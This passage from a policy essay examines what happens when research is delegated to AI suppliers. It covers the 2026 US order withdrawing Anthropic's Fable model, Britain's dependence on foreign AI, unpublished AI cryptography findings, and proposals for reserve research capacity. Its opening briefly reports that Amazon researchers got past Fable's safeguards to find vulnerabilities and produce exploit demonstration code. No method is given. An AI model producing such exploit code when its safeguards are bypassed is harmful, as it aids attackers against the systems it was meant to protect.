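The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected that this did not justify recalling the model, because less capable models could do the same. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including a small, older Claude model and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Most of the public detail about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small.

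Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department's letter as saying that a licence "is no longer required". Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which might concern foreign buyers of research.

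Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models so that officials could test them before release. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government approved its use by some American organisations on June 26, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

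OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, for security reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 government-approved companies could use it at first. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the general release would follow on July 9.

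In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI never needed permission and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", pointing to a June 2 executive order that rules out compulsory licensing. A request is legally very different from an order, but in either case a scientist outside the 20 companies couldn't use GPT-5.6 for those two weeks.

### What researchers lost

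There is little evidence of how much the cut-off harmed research beyond individual experiences and opinions, and no one appears to have measured how much scientific work it delayed. A writer at ServeTheHome, a technology site, had been making solid progress on a software project with Fable, but the project "was stopped in its tracks" because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that some cybersecurity experts thought the order could backfire, because defenders use the same tools as attackers.

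The effect was probably small. The public had been able to use Fable for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and most scientists could go back to working as they had on June 8. The episode is good evidence that a government can end access within hours, but it doesn't show what would happen to an institution that had relied on such a model for ten years.

The order may also have ended sooner because it affected Americans. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, its American customers would have kept Fable and had much less reason to complain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. If suppliers adopt them, a future order could cut off only foreigners and might last longer.

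### Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers

The order alarmed politicians in countries that use American AI. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was already studying how the country should use its science in foreign policy. Its report, *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on July 7, warned that Britain might not be able to count on even its allies for technologies that matter to its economy and security. In a Commons debate two days later, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the American decision proved "there is actually a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026).

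The government's policy had relied partly on leverage, the idea that a country doesn't need to own every part of a technology if it makes something that others can't do without. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee thought the June order showed the weakness of this approach. Leverage works when the other country fears retaliation, but the American order barred all foreigners, and Britain had no obvious way to make the United States regret including the British.

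According to Out-Law's *Tech sovereignty*, the committee asked the government to explain how it would balance domestic capability against dependence on trusted partners and wider alliances. The government had refused to list the technologies it most wanted to secure. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, had said such a list would reveal the country's vulnerabilities to its enemies. The committee replied that Russia and China probably knew them already, while British companies were "in the dark". It suggested that ministers could share the list in confidence with Parliament's intelligence committee if secrecy was essential.

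Researchers at the Oxford Martin School gave MPs figures on one of these vulnerabilities the day before the report appeared. Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent, according to the school's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and manage it through a "control plane", the software that controls who can use the machines. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, told MPs that servers in British data centres could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

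The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report. On September 7, exactly two months after this one, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, made a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), but it isn't a reply to the committee. It is mainly about what frontier models can do and the summer's incidents with AI agents, though Narayan also says that Britain should develop and use the most advanced AI instead of watching others do so.

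The UK government has a £1.1 billion plan to address the problem, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chips, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. In a parliamentary answer reported by UK Defence Journal, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said that the concentration of AI development in a few foreign countries makes it harder to combine the capabilities Britain wants with the "freedom of action" it needs.

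### How an interruption becomes lasting harm

A customer that loses its supplier can wait for access to return or start doing the research itself. Its losses stop at whichever comes first, so

expected yearly loss = p × L × min(D, R)

Here p is the annual chance that an interruption begins, L is what the customer loses for each year without research, D is the interruption's length in years, and R is the number of years the customer needs to restore its own research. The term min(D, R) is the smaller of D and R.

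Suppose p is 5 percent and an interruption lasts three years. If the council has let its researchers go and would need ten years to train new ones, it waits the full three years, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 3L = 0.15L a year. If it has kept a reserve of staff and equipment that can restore its research in one year, the expected loss falls to 0.05L a year. With L at $200 million, the reserve saves an average of $20 million a year and is worth having if it costs less than that.

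| Length of interruption | Expected yearly loss if recovery takes ten years | Expected yearly loss if recovery takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 0.003L | 0.003L |
| One year | 0.05L | 0.05L |
| Three years | 0.15L | 0.05L |
| Permanent | 0.5L | 0.05L |

The reserve helps only when the interruption is long. It makes no difference in the first two rows, because access returns before the council could finish rebuilding, or just as it finishes.

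R also grows with time. In the first year after the council delegates its research, it still employs its scientists, who could resume their old projects within weeks. Twenty years later, the council would have lost most of its research skill, and the same government order would do far more damage even though the supplier had not changed.

Britain's atomic bomb project went through a long interruption of this kind after the US Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946. The act stopped the United States from sharing its nuclear secrets, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958. Britain was still able to test its own bomb in 1952, largely because some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Its success probably also helped persuade the United States to cooperate again. A reserve can therefore shorten an interruption as well as limit the harm.

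The formula assumes that losing access does equal harm in every year, but governments are most likely to restrict exports during a war or a pandemic, when research is most valuable. If L in such a year is ten times its usual value, using an average L makes the reserve look much less useful than it is. Some losses also continue after access returns, such as a resistant infection that spread through hospitals while the council couldn't study it.

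Nobody knows the value of p. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called the June order the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Gartner expected it to happen again. One case shows that p isn't zero, but it isn't enough evidence to distinguish a probability of 1 percent from one of 20 percent.

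### Whether the risk is worth insuring against

A critic could accept the formula and still think that the council should keep no reserve. The US government reversed its order within three weeks, and the older models worked throughout. If every future interruption is like this one, the council will lose very little by waiting. This objection is fair as applied to June 2026, so the case for a reserve has to rest on longer interruptions, for which the evidence comes from other technologies.

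Suppliers also need their customers. Anthropic opposed the order publicly, apologised to users and restored access the day after the controls ended. A company that cut off hospitals without good reason would soon lose business to its rivals. But this commercial pressure protects the council mainly against the supplier's own decisions, and in June the order forced Anthropic to stop selling Fable even though it wanted to continue.

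The council could use several suppliers. Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, argues that countries will benefit less from owning one model than from being able to evaluate, select and combine many. Using several suppliers protects well against a bankruptcy, a price rise or a broken data centre. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is only 0.25 percent. Using two suppliers protects much less against a government that can stop both. In June 2026 the United States restricted the newest models of Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other.

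Complete self-sufficiency would be extremely expensive, and for most countries impossible. An article from Brookings, an American think tank, argues that no nation, not even the United States or China, can develop AI alone, because each depends on others for some part of the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that even countries such as India can achieve much sovereignty over AI. A poor country that spent its science budget on an inferior national model might do less research than one that bought access and accepted the risk of losing it.

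A research reserve is much cheaper than a national frontier model, however. Keeping 100 researchers at $150,000 each would cost the council $15 million a year, less than the $20 million that the reserve saves in the three-year example. The researchers would also be useful every day for judging what the council bought. It is uncertain whether 100 people could restore the council's research in a year, and this would depend partly on what tools they had left.

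### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model could be the most important of those tools, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the council has already downloaded. The council could continue more of its work if the best open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones. A three-month gap would be a minor setback for most research on hospital infections, because the council would still have a model roughly as good as the best one customers could buy three months earlier.

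Models such as Mythos, which only vetted partners can use, may be further ahead still. The council would also need computers to run the model. If it rented them from an American cloud company, an order to that company could stop the downloaded model too. By the Oxford figures, most of Britain's AI computing capacity is in this position. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted by SC Media UK, thinks secure infrastructure and open-weight models can give a business "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" as long as companies abroad control the most capable models.

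The fallback would probably not survive superintelligence. A three-month gap may matter much more if AI speeds up research. At ten times today's pace, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, a model three months behind would lack progress that now takes two and a half years. The gap could also widen, since the leading companies would have the best AI scientists working on their next models.

The bigger danger is that developers stop publishing their best models. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The US government withdrew Fable, which had strong safeguards, because of a few software vulnerabilities. A government that did this is unlikely to let a company publish the weights of a system that could design weapons better than any expert. It might be right to refuse, and other governments might well refuse too. By publishing,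 a developer with a real lead would also give away something extremely valuable.

If publication stopped, a fallback might recover only part of what the customer had lost. Suppose the council restores its research after one year using an old model that does only a fifth of what the superintelligent one did. In a three-year interruption, the council would lose all of the first year's research and 80 percent of the next two years'. Its expected yearly loss would be 0.05 × (1 + 0.8 × 2)L = 0.13L, only slightly less than the 0.15L it would lose with no reserve.

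But an old model doesn't become less capable because a new one exists. If the last open-weight model could find treatments for most infections, the council could keep using it for decades, even if the owners of newer systems were far ahead. The council would need to have downloaded the model before publication stopped, and to have kept its own computers and people who could still do research with it.

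## Concentration of knowledge among those who own the systems

The health research council could keep its access to the supplier's AI system and still fall further behind the supplier in what it knows. The owner of an AI scientist can use stronger models before anyone else gets them and keep the results unpublished. It may be able to see what its customers are working on. It can also train its models on everything other scientists publish while publishing little itself.

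### Early use and unpublished results

AI companies usually have a new model for some time before they sell access to it. Suppose the council's supplier has one for four months before the council does, and asks it for ideas about hospital infections. By the time the council gets the model and its list of 900 ideas, the supplier may already have tested the best 20 and applied for patents on five, and the council couldn't tell this from the list.

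Caution about releasing a model can lengthen this head start. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would at first let only trusted testers use the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos in a similar way. Companies have good reasons for such limits, but the limits leave a company with abilities that few others have unless it also restricts its own use of the model.

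AI companies have also begun to do their own science. Anthropic has run a biology laboratory near San Francisco since spring 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Drug companies also have private laboratories, but they don't normally supply the system that proposes their competitors' experiments.

Secret knowledge of what fails can be as valuable as a secret discovery. If an AI supplier already knows that 15 of a research council's 40 planned studies will fail, the council will spend money to learn what the supplier could have told it. A supplier that runs thousands of projects will learn of more failures than any single laboratory.

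Companies do publish a good deal. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that outsiders can easily check the HAWK attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check because, even with a machine-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that the statement proved is the right one.

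Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use, and they kept the details secret.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

On December 2, three US federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. In the joint statement, which the NSA published, the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA alone, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat".

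OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on December 5 that the findings were theirs. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say that each company separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They reported these to the US government and discussed with officials how much to make public and how soon. Both have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

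The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newest American standards, which use different mathematics. Outsiders have little information to judge these claims. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely.

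The evidence that the government tried to stop the research is less solid. *The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and a day later neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026) also reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

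The companies' joint statement does not announce a pause or mention a request for one. The NSA pushed back on the reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, thinks companies should be careful about what they disclose but shouldn't slow the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop trying, adversaries may find the weakness first, since nobody can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country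 or a few laboratories. She welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. OpenAI and Anthropic cite her article in their statement.

Her argument is persuasive about finding weaknesses, because people can't replace a weak cipher until somebody knows it is weak. It is less persuasive about turning a weakness into a working attack. Defenders may not need a working attack to start replacing the cipher, and a thief would find one much more useful than just knowing the cipher is weak. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

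### Who decides what is too dangerous to publish

The companies have strong reasons to keep such findings secret for a while. If they published a working method for breaking the cipher that protects the council's patient records, criminals could use it the same day, while hospitals might need years to replace their equipment. People who find software flaws often tell the maker privately and publish after a deadline, commonly 90 days. A flaw in a cipher's mathematics takes longer to fix, because every product that uses the cipher has to change. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

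Secrecy can also do harm. The NSA knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. In April 2017, a group of hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. The WannaCry attack used it a month later and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. They would have had far more time if the NSA had warned Microsoft when it first found the flaw.

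Nobody who knows about the 2026 findings is a neutral judge of whether to publish them. An AI company can use danger as an excuse to keep a valuable method from its rivals, or play down a danger to avoid regulation. The NSA is supposed to protect American systems, but it might also want to use a weakness that foreign governments don't know about. A British or Kenyan hospital relies on the same ciphers but has no say in whether the findings are published.

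Independent experts can make this judgement if they are allowed to read the work. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board of outside experts first recommended that journals leave out the details. In 2012, after reading revised versions of both papers, it supported publishing them in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The split vote suggests that the question was hard even for experts who had read the papers. A similar group of cryptographers, some from other countries, could examine the 2026 findings in confidence, but only if the companies and the US government agreed.

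### What a supplier can learn from its customers

A supplier runs its customers' requests on computers that it controls, so it can often find out what they are studying. Contracts may forbid it to read those requests or train models on them, but even a count by topic could be valuable. If eight hospitals suddenly asked about the same stomach medicine, the supplier could guess that the medicine was worth studying without reading the requests. Software can sort requests by topic, as it did in OpenAI's study of scientists' messages.

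An AI company that sells research tools and also does its own research has an incentive to use its customers' private data to decide what to research. Amazon has a similar conflict of interest, because it sells its own goods and also runs the marketplace where other companies sell theirs. In 2020 the European Commission accused it of using those companies' private sales data to decide which products to sell. Amazon disagreed, but promised in 2022 not to use such data for its competing retail business. Customers of an AI company may find misuse even harder to detect, because two laboratories can easily have the same idea independently.

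### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, and Anthropic said that Claude found the new system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

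*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, the team had studied the enzymes involved for four years. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying the work. He thought it more likely that people had guided Claude's search more than the company suggested.

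The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them. This answers the most serious suspicion but not Mestre's own suggestion, since Anthropic's scientists could have steered the search without seeing the Copenhagen team's chats. Or Claude may have found the enzymes with very little help, since two groups that look for similar patterns in similar data will sometimes find the same thing.

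The public evidence isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Records of who opened which conversations, and of every instruction the agents received, would help a great deal, but those records belong to Anthropic. An independent auditor could examine them without publishing the Copenhagen team's research.

Even if Anthropic did nothing wrong, the case is discouraging for small research groups. In 21 hours, 950 agents work almost 20,000 hours in total, about as many as one person works in ten years. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a scientist's, but a team with a four-year lead on a subject can evidently lose it within a day. Some scientists may respond by telling AI systems less, which makes the systems less useful to them, or by publishing sooner than they would like.

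### Published science as raw material

Publishing earns a research team credit but also supplies AI companies with training data. Jeannot argues that researchers outside the large AI programmes will keep publishing papers and data, which those programmes will absorb. In this account, the researchers can't use the programmes' systems or even fully read the science the systems produce. Jeannot calls this "epistemic extraction" and compares it to the way colonies supplied raw materials to another country's factories.

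Comparing scientists whose papers train a model to a colony that ships its cotton abroad is unfair in one respect, because the colony no longer has the cotton, while the scientists and everyone else still have the papers. Outsiders also get some benefits in return, such as free access for researchers. But they still fall behind the owner of the AI system. If all other scientists publish 1,000 units of knowledge, and the owner produces 500 more but publishes only 50 of them, the owner can draw on 1,500 units and everyone else on 1,050.

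| | Public knowledge | What the owner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Other scientists publish 1,000 units | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Other scientists publish only 400 units | 450 | 900 |

In the first row, the owner knows about 1.4 times as much as the public. If other scientists try to protect themselves by publishing only 400 units, the owner knows less than before but twice as much as the public. Withholding research may help one team, but if every team does it, they all become more dependent on the owner.

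AlphaFold shows that owners can give back a great deal and later give less. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists around the world had deposited protein structures since 1971. The company published the code for AlphaFold 2 and by 2022 had released more than 200 million predicted structures for anyone to use. When it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it did not release the code. Scientists protested, and that November the company released the code for academic but not commercial use.

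Jeannot also expects leading scientists to move to the few institutions with the best AI. Scientists elsewhere might then be less able to criticise what those institutions produce, because they would work with different tools and at a different speed. This is a prediction without data, though it fits the earlier evidence that people need to do research to judge it.

### From knowledge to power

A company or state can know far more than others without having power over them. To show that concentrated knowledge will lead to concentrated power, someone would have to establish three premises:

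1. Exclusive knowledge gives its owner an economic or military advantage.
2. The advantage lasts long enough for the owner to use it.
3. Outsiders can't see the advantage or contest it.

Some knowledge could give a country power over others if it alone had it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the technology would have advanced as much as it would in a century at today's pace. Nuclear powers rely on submarines that enemies can't find to strike back after a surprise attack. If only one country learned to find them, it could threaten the others in a way it can't now.

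Knowledge doesn't turn into power by itself, though. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues, who all work at OpenAI, in an interview that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. A country that knew how to find submarines would still have to build the sensors and train crews. Commercial knowledge often becomes public when its owner uses it. A company has to show regulators how well a new drug works, rivals can take a new machine apart, and patent applications normally become public after 18 months. The owner can still make a lot of money from a patent, but others can read it and build on it. The premise is therefore strongest for knowledge that is useful while it stays hidden, such as ways to break codes, predict markets or train better AI.

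The evidence on how long secrets last is mixed. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, and it became the basis of much internet security. GCHQ had made little use of its four-year lead, and did not acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

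In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret software flaws and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of them within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, estimated that 15 to 20 percent are rediscovered each year. If these rates stayed constant, a secret would have a 56 percent chance of lasting ten years at 5.7 percent a year and an 11 percent chance at 20 percent.

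Rival AI companies should make rediscovery faster, because they train similar models and often try them on the same problems. OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP at almost the same time, and both found weaknesses in cryptography within a few months, although they haven't made clear whether these were the same weaknesses. But rivals spread knowledge only if they publish or compete, since everyone else is hardly better off when three companies keep the same secret than when one does.

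Faster rediscovery also has to keep up with faster discovery. The number of exclusive findings an owner has at any time is roughly

exclusive findings = new findings per year × average years each stays exclusive

| Situation | New findings per year | Years each stays exclusive | Exclusive findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| AI speeds up discovery only | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Rediscovery also becomes four times faster | 100 | 1 | 100 |
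| Rediscovery also becomes ten times faster | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |

In the third row, no secret lasts more than about a year, yet the owner has more than twice as many secrets as before. The second premise can therefore be true even if every secret soon gets out. If only one company or state owned a superintelligence, the second row would be much more likely, because outsiders would have no comparable system to help them catch up. If several owners had similar systems, the outcome could be closer to the last row.

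There is good evidence that outsiders often can't tell what an owner knows. On November 28, 2026, Cook (2026), a mathematician who works on cryptography, gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to doubt rumours that AI companies were holding back breakthroughs in encryption. A week later the companies confirmed that they had unpublished findings, but outsiders still could not tell how serious these were. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the mixed messages confused cybersecurity experts and that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

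An earlier case suggests that such uncertainty can last much longer. The NSA had a hand in the design of DES, a cipher that the United States adopted as a standard in 1977, and many outsiders suspected that it had planted a weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers of this kind and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Its designers at IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it, but had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. For some 16 years, outsiders couldn't tell that this part of the design was protecting them. (They were right to complain that the cipher's key was too short, which anyone could see.)

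People can still contest power without knowing the secrets of those who hold it. Governments tax companies, break up monopolies and order products off the market without understanding how every product works. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable within hours. A company that kept important discoveries to itself would still need electricity, chips and permission to operate. The third premise is therefore weaker for a company acting alone than for a state or a company that shares its secrets only with a state.

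The events of 2026 look more like this last arrangement. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, the companies have a powerful overseer, but American voters can't judge its decisions and foreign governments can't appeal them. Private talks about the cryptography findings had been going on since the summer, but other countries that relied on the same ciphers received a public warning only in December.

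## Ways to delegate research and keep independent capacity

A country that gets a public warning months late needs some ability to do its own research, and so does a council that can't tell what its supplier knows. Delegation does harm in several ways, and most remedies address only one or two of them.

| Remedy | Main harm it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part test for delegation | People lose control of the agenda and the skill to question it | Proposal |
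| Labels on unexplained results | People rely on findings that nobody understands | Proposal |
| Intelligent-customer duty | Buyers can't judge what they buy | In use at British nuclear sites, only an idea for AI research |
| Reserve team | Loss of access | Idea |
| Training periods without AI | Lost skill | Proposal, though some courses and examinations already ban AI |
| Funding rules that protect variety | Narrower choice of questions | A few funders have them |
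| Several suppliers | Loss of access, high prices | Open to any buyer now |
| Public or open models | Loss of access, owners' influence over questions | Exist, but trail the best closed models |
| Guaranteed-access agreements | Loss of access | Britain has promised to explore ways to provide access |
| Duty to publish | Knowledge stays with a few owners | Law for many clinical trials, only an idea for AI companies |

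### A test for each task

Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for whether to give a research task to AI. The first part, human understanding, rules out delegation unless scientists, as a community, could still make sense of the results on their own, argue for them and challenge them, and will keep the skills to do so. Under the second part, human direction, accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its representative institutions would decide the goals and uses of research, while scientists would decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

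At the health research council, the test would divide the work roughly like this:

| Phase | What the AI system could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest that a stomach medicine makes patients prone to infection | A named researcher decides whether to study it, within the board's priorities |
| Choosing a method | Propose a records study and criticise the team's own plan | The team adopts a method only when it can judge whether the method fits |
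| Doing the study | Screen thousands of papers and analyse ward records | Staff interview nurses themselves, and beginners do the whole study without AI |
| Checking the result | Rerun the analysis and fix routine bugs | The team works out the cause of any error that changes the result |
| Interpreting it | Offer other readings once the team has its own | A named author answers for the conclusion |
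| Writing | Polish an argument the authors have already worked out | The authors can defend every claim |
| Reviewing others' work | Check statistics, code and references, and repeat studies | A named reviewer judges the central argument |
| Supervising | Help beginners where the supervisor allows it | Senior staff decide when a beginner is ready to rely on AI |

Researchers can delegate more of the checking than of any other task, because confirming that a result reproduces doesn't by itself create new understanding. They can delegate much less of the interviewing, since they learn about a ward partly by talking to the people who work there. Heidari and Mohseni call these divisions defaults, which each field can change if it still passes the test.

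In Heidari and Mohseni's own paper, Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test, which was used with minor changes, and identified four of the main objections the paper answers. The paper's standard allows this as long as Heidari and Mohseni can defend the test without Claude, which anyone can check by asking them.

However, the test has a serious gap because it assesses what the whole scientific community can do, while individual organisations decide what to delegate. If 50 councils study hospital infections and one dismisses its microbiologists, the community still passes the test because the other 49 teams remain. Each council can use this reasoning to dismiss its own microbiologists, until none of the 50 has any.

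### Labels and AI-use plans

Heidari and Mohseni want a label for results that scientists don't yet understand. A paper on the council's new drug would state that it works and that nobody can yet explain why. A later paper that based advice on the drug would have to repeat the warning, so that scientists building on the result would know it was still unexplained. Funders would pay people to find the explanations, starting with results whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect what people decide to pursue.

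Suppose the council gets 50 unexplained results a year, and explaining each one takes two scientists a year of work, at $150,000 per scientist. Explaining all 50 would cost $15 million, while explaining the ten most important would cost $3 million. The labels would cost almost nothing. They could fail because authors may claim to understand results they don't, to look better, and because readers may stop noticing a warning that appears on nearly every paper. A referee can expose a false claim by asking the authors to explain the result, but only if the referee knows enough to recognise a bad explanation.

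Heidari and Mohseni also propose that funders ask applicants for an AI-use plan stating where a project will use AI and how the team will continue to understand and control the work. The third edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (May 2026) already advises funders to do part of this, by asking applicants what role AI would play in their research.

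A useful plan would be detailed. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, explains that someone who delegates data analysis to an AI agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether the results reproduce. An applicant to the council could promise to keep those records and have a student repeat one analysis by hand. But an AI system could write an excellent plan for a team that never meant to follow it, so the council would have to question some teams when their grants ended.

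### The urgent-need exception

Doctors could already use an unexplained drug that had passed its trials, without any exception to these rules. Heidari and Mohseni add an exception for emergencies in which the research itself has to skip the work of understanding, for example by letting AI carry out and interpret a whole study alone. It has four conditions:

1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on it democratically.
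3. They disclose it.
4. The results get priority for later understanding.

Even then, people keep control of the goals.

Suppose a new infection is killing 200 patients a week, and the exception would bring a treatment five weeks sooner. That would save 1,000 lives, but 600 of those patients would die if parliament took three weeks to approve the exception. Parliament could avoid this delay by deciding in advance who may declare an emergency and for how long. The time limit matters because governments find exceptions convenient. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

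"Exceptional" is also hard to define. Cancer kills far more people every week than most outbreaks, so a cancer patient could reasonably ask why the exception doesn't cover cancer research. One answer is that an outbreak ends, while an exception for cancer research would last for decades, long enough for the field to lose the skills the rule protects. This doesn't help the patient, but it is a good reason to treat the two differently.

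### People who can judge research and restart it

Every public body that buys research would have an intelligent-customer duty like the one for nuclear sites. The council would need an outside regulator's approval before cutting its scientific staff.

The main cost is salaries. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). *AI Preparedness*, a list of policy options for Europe from the think tank CFG, recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay. Paying 20 people $400,000 each instead of $150,000 would cost the council another $5 million a year. The duty could also turn into paperwork if the regulator lacks experts of its own, because it could then only check that the council has filled in the forms.

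A reserve team would go further and keep the ability to restart the council's most important research if the supplier disappeared. The council should test this ability, for example by cutting off the team's access to the supplier for four weeks a year and having it investigate an unfamiliar outbreak. For 100 researchers, this would cost about $1.2 million in salaries, minus the value of the work they do during the drill. The council would then have some evidence of how long recovery takes, instead of a guess.

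It might also show that the team is too small. In Henrich's model, with the numbers used earlier, a group of 100 gradually loses skill, so the council's reserve would have to train with reserves elsewhere. Good scientists may not want to spend their careers using second-best tools, so the council could rotate its staff through the team for one year in every five, which would also spread the skills more widely.

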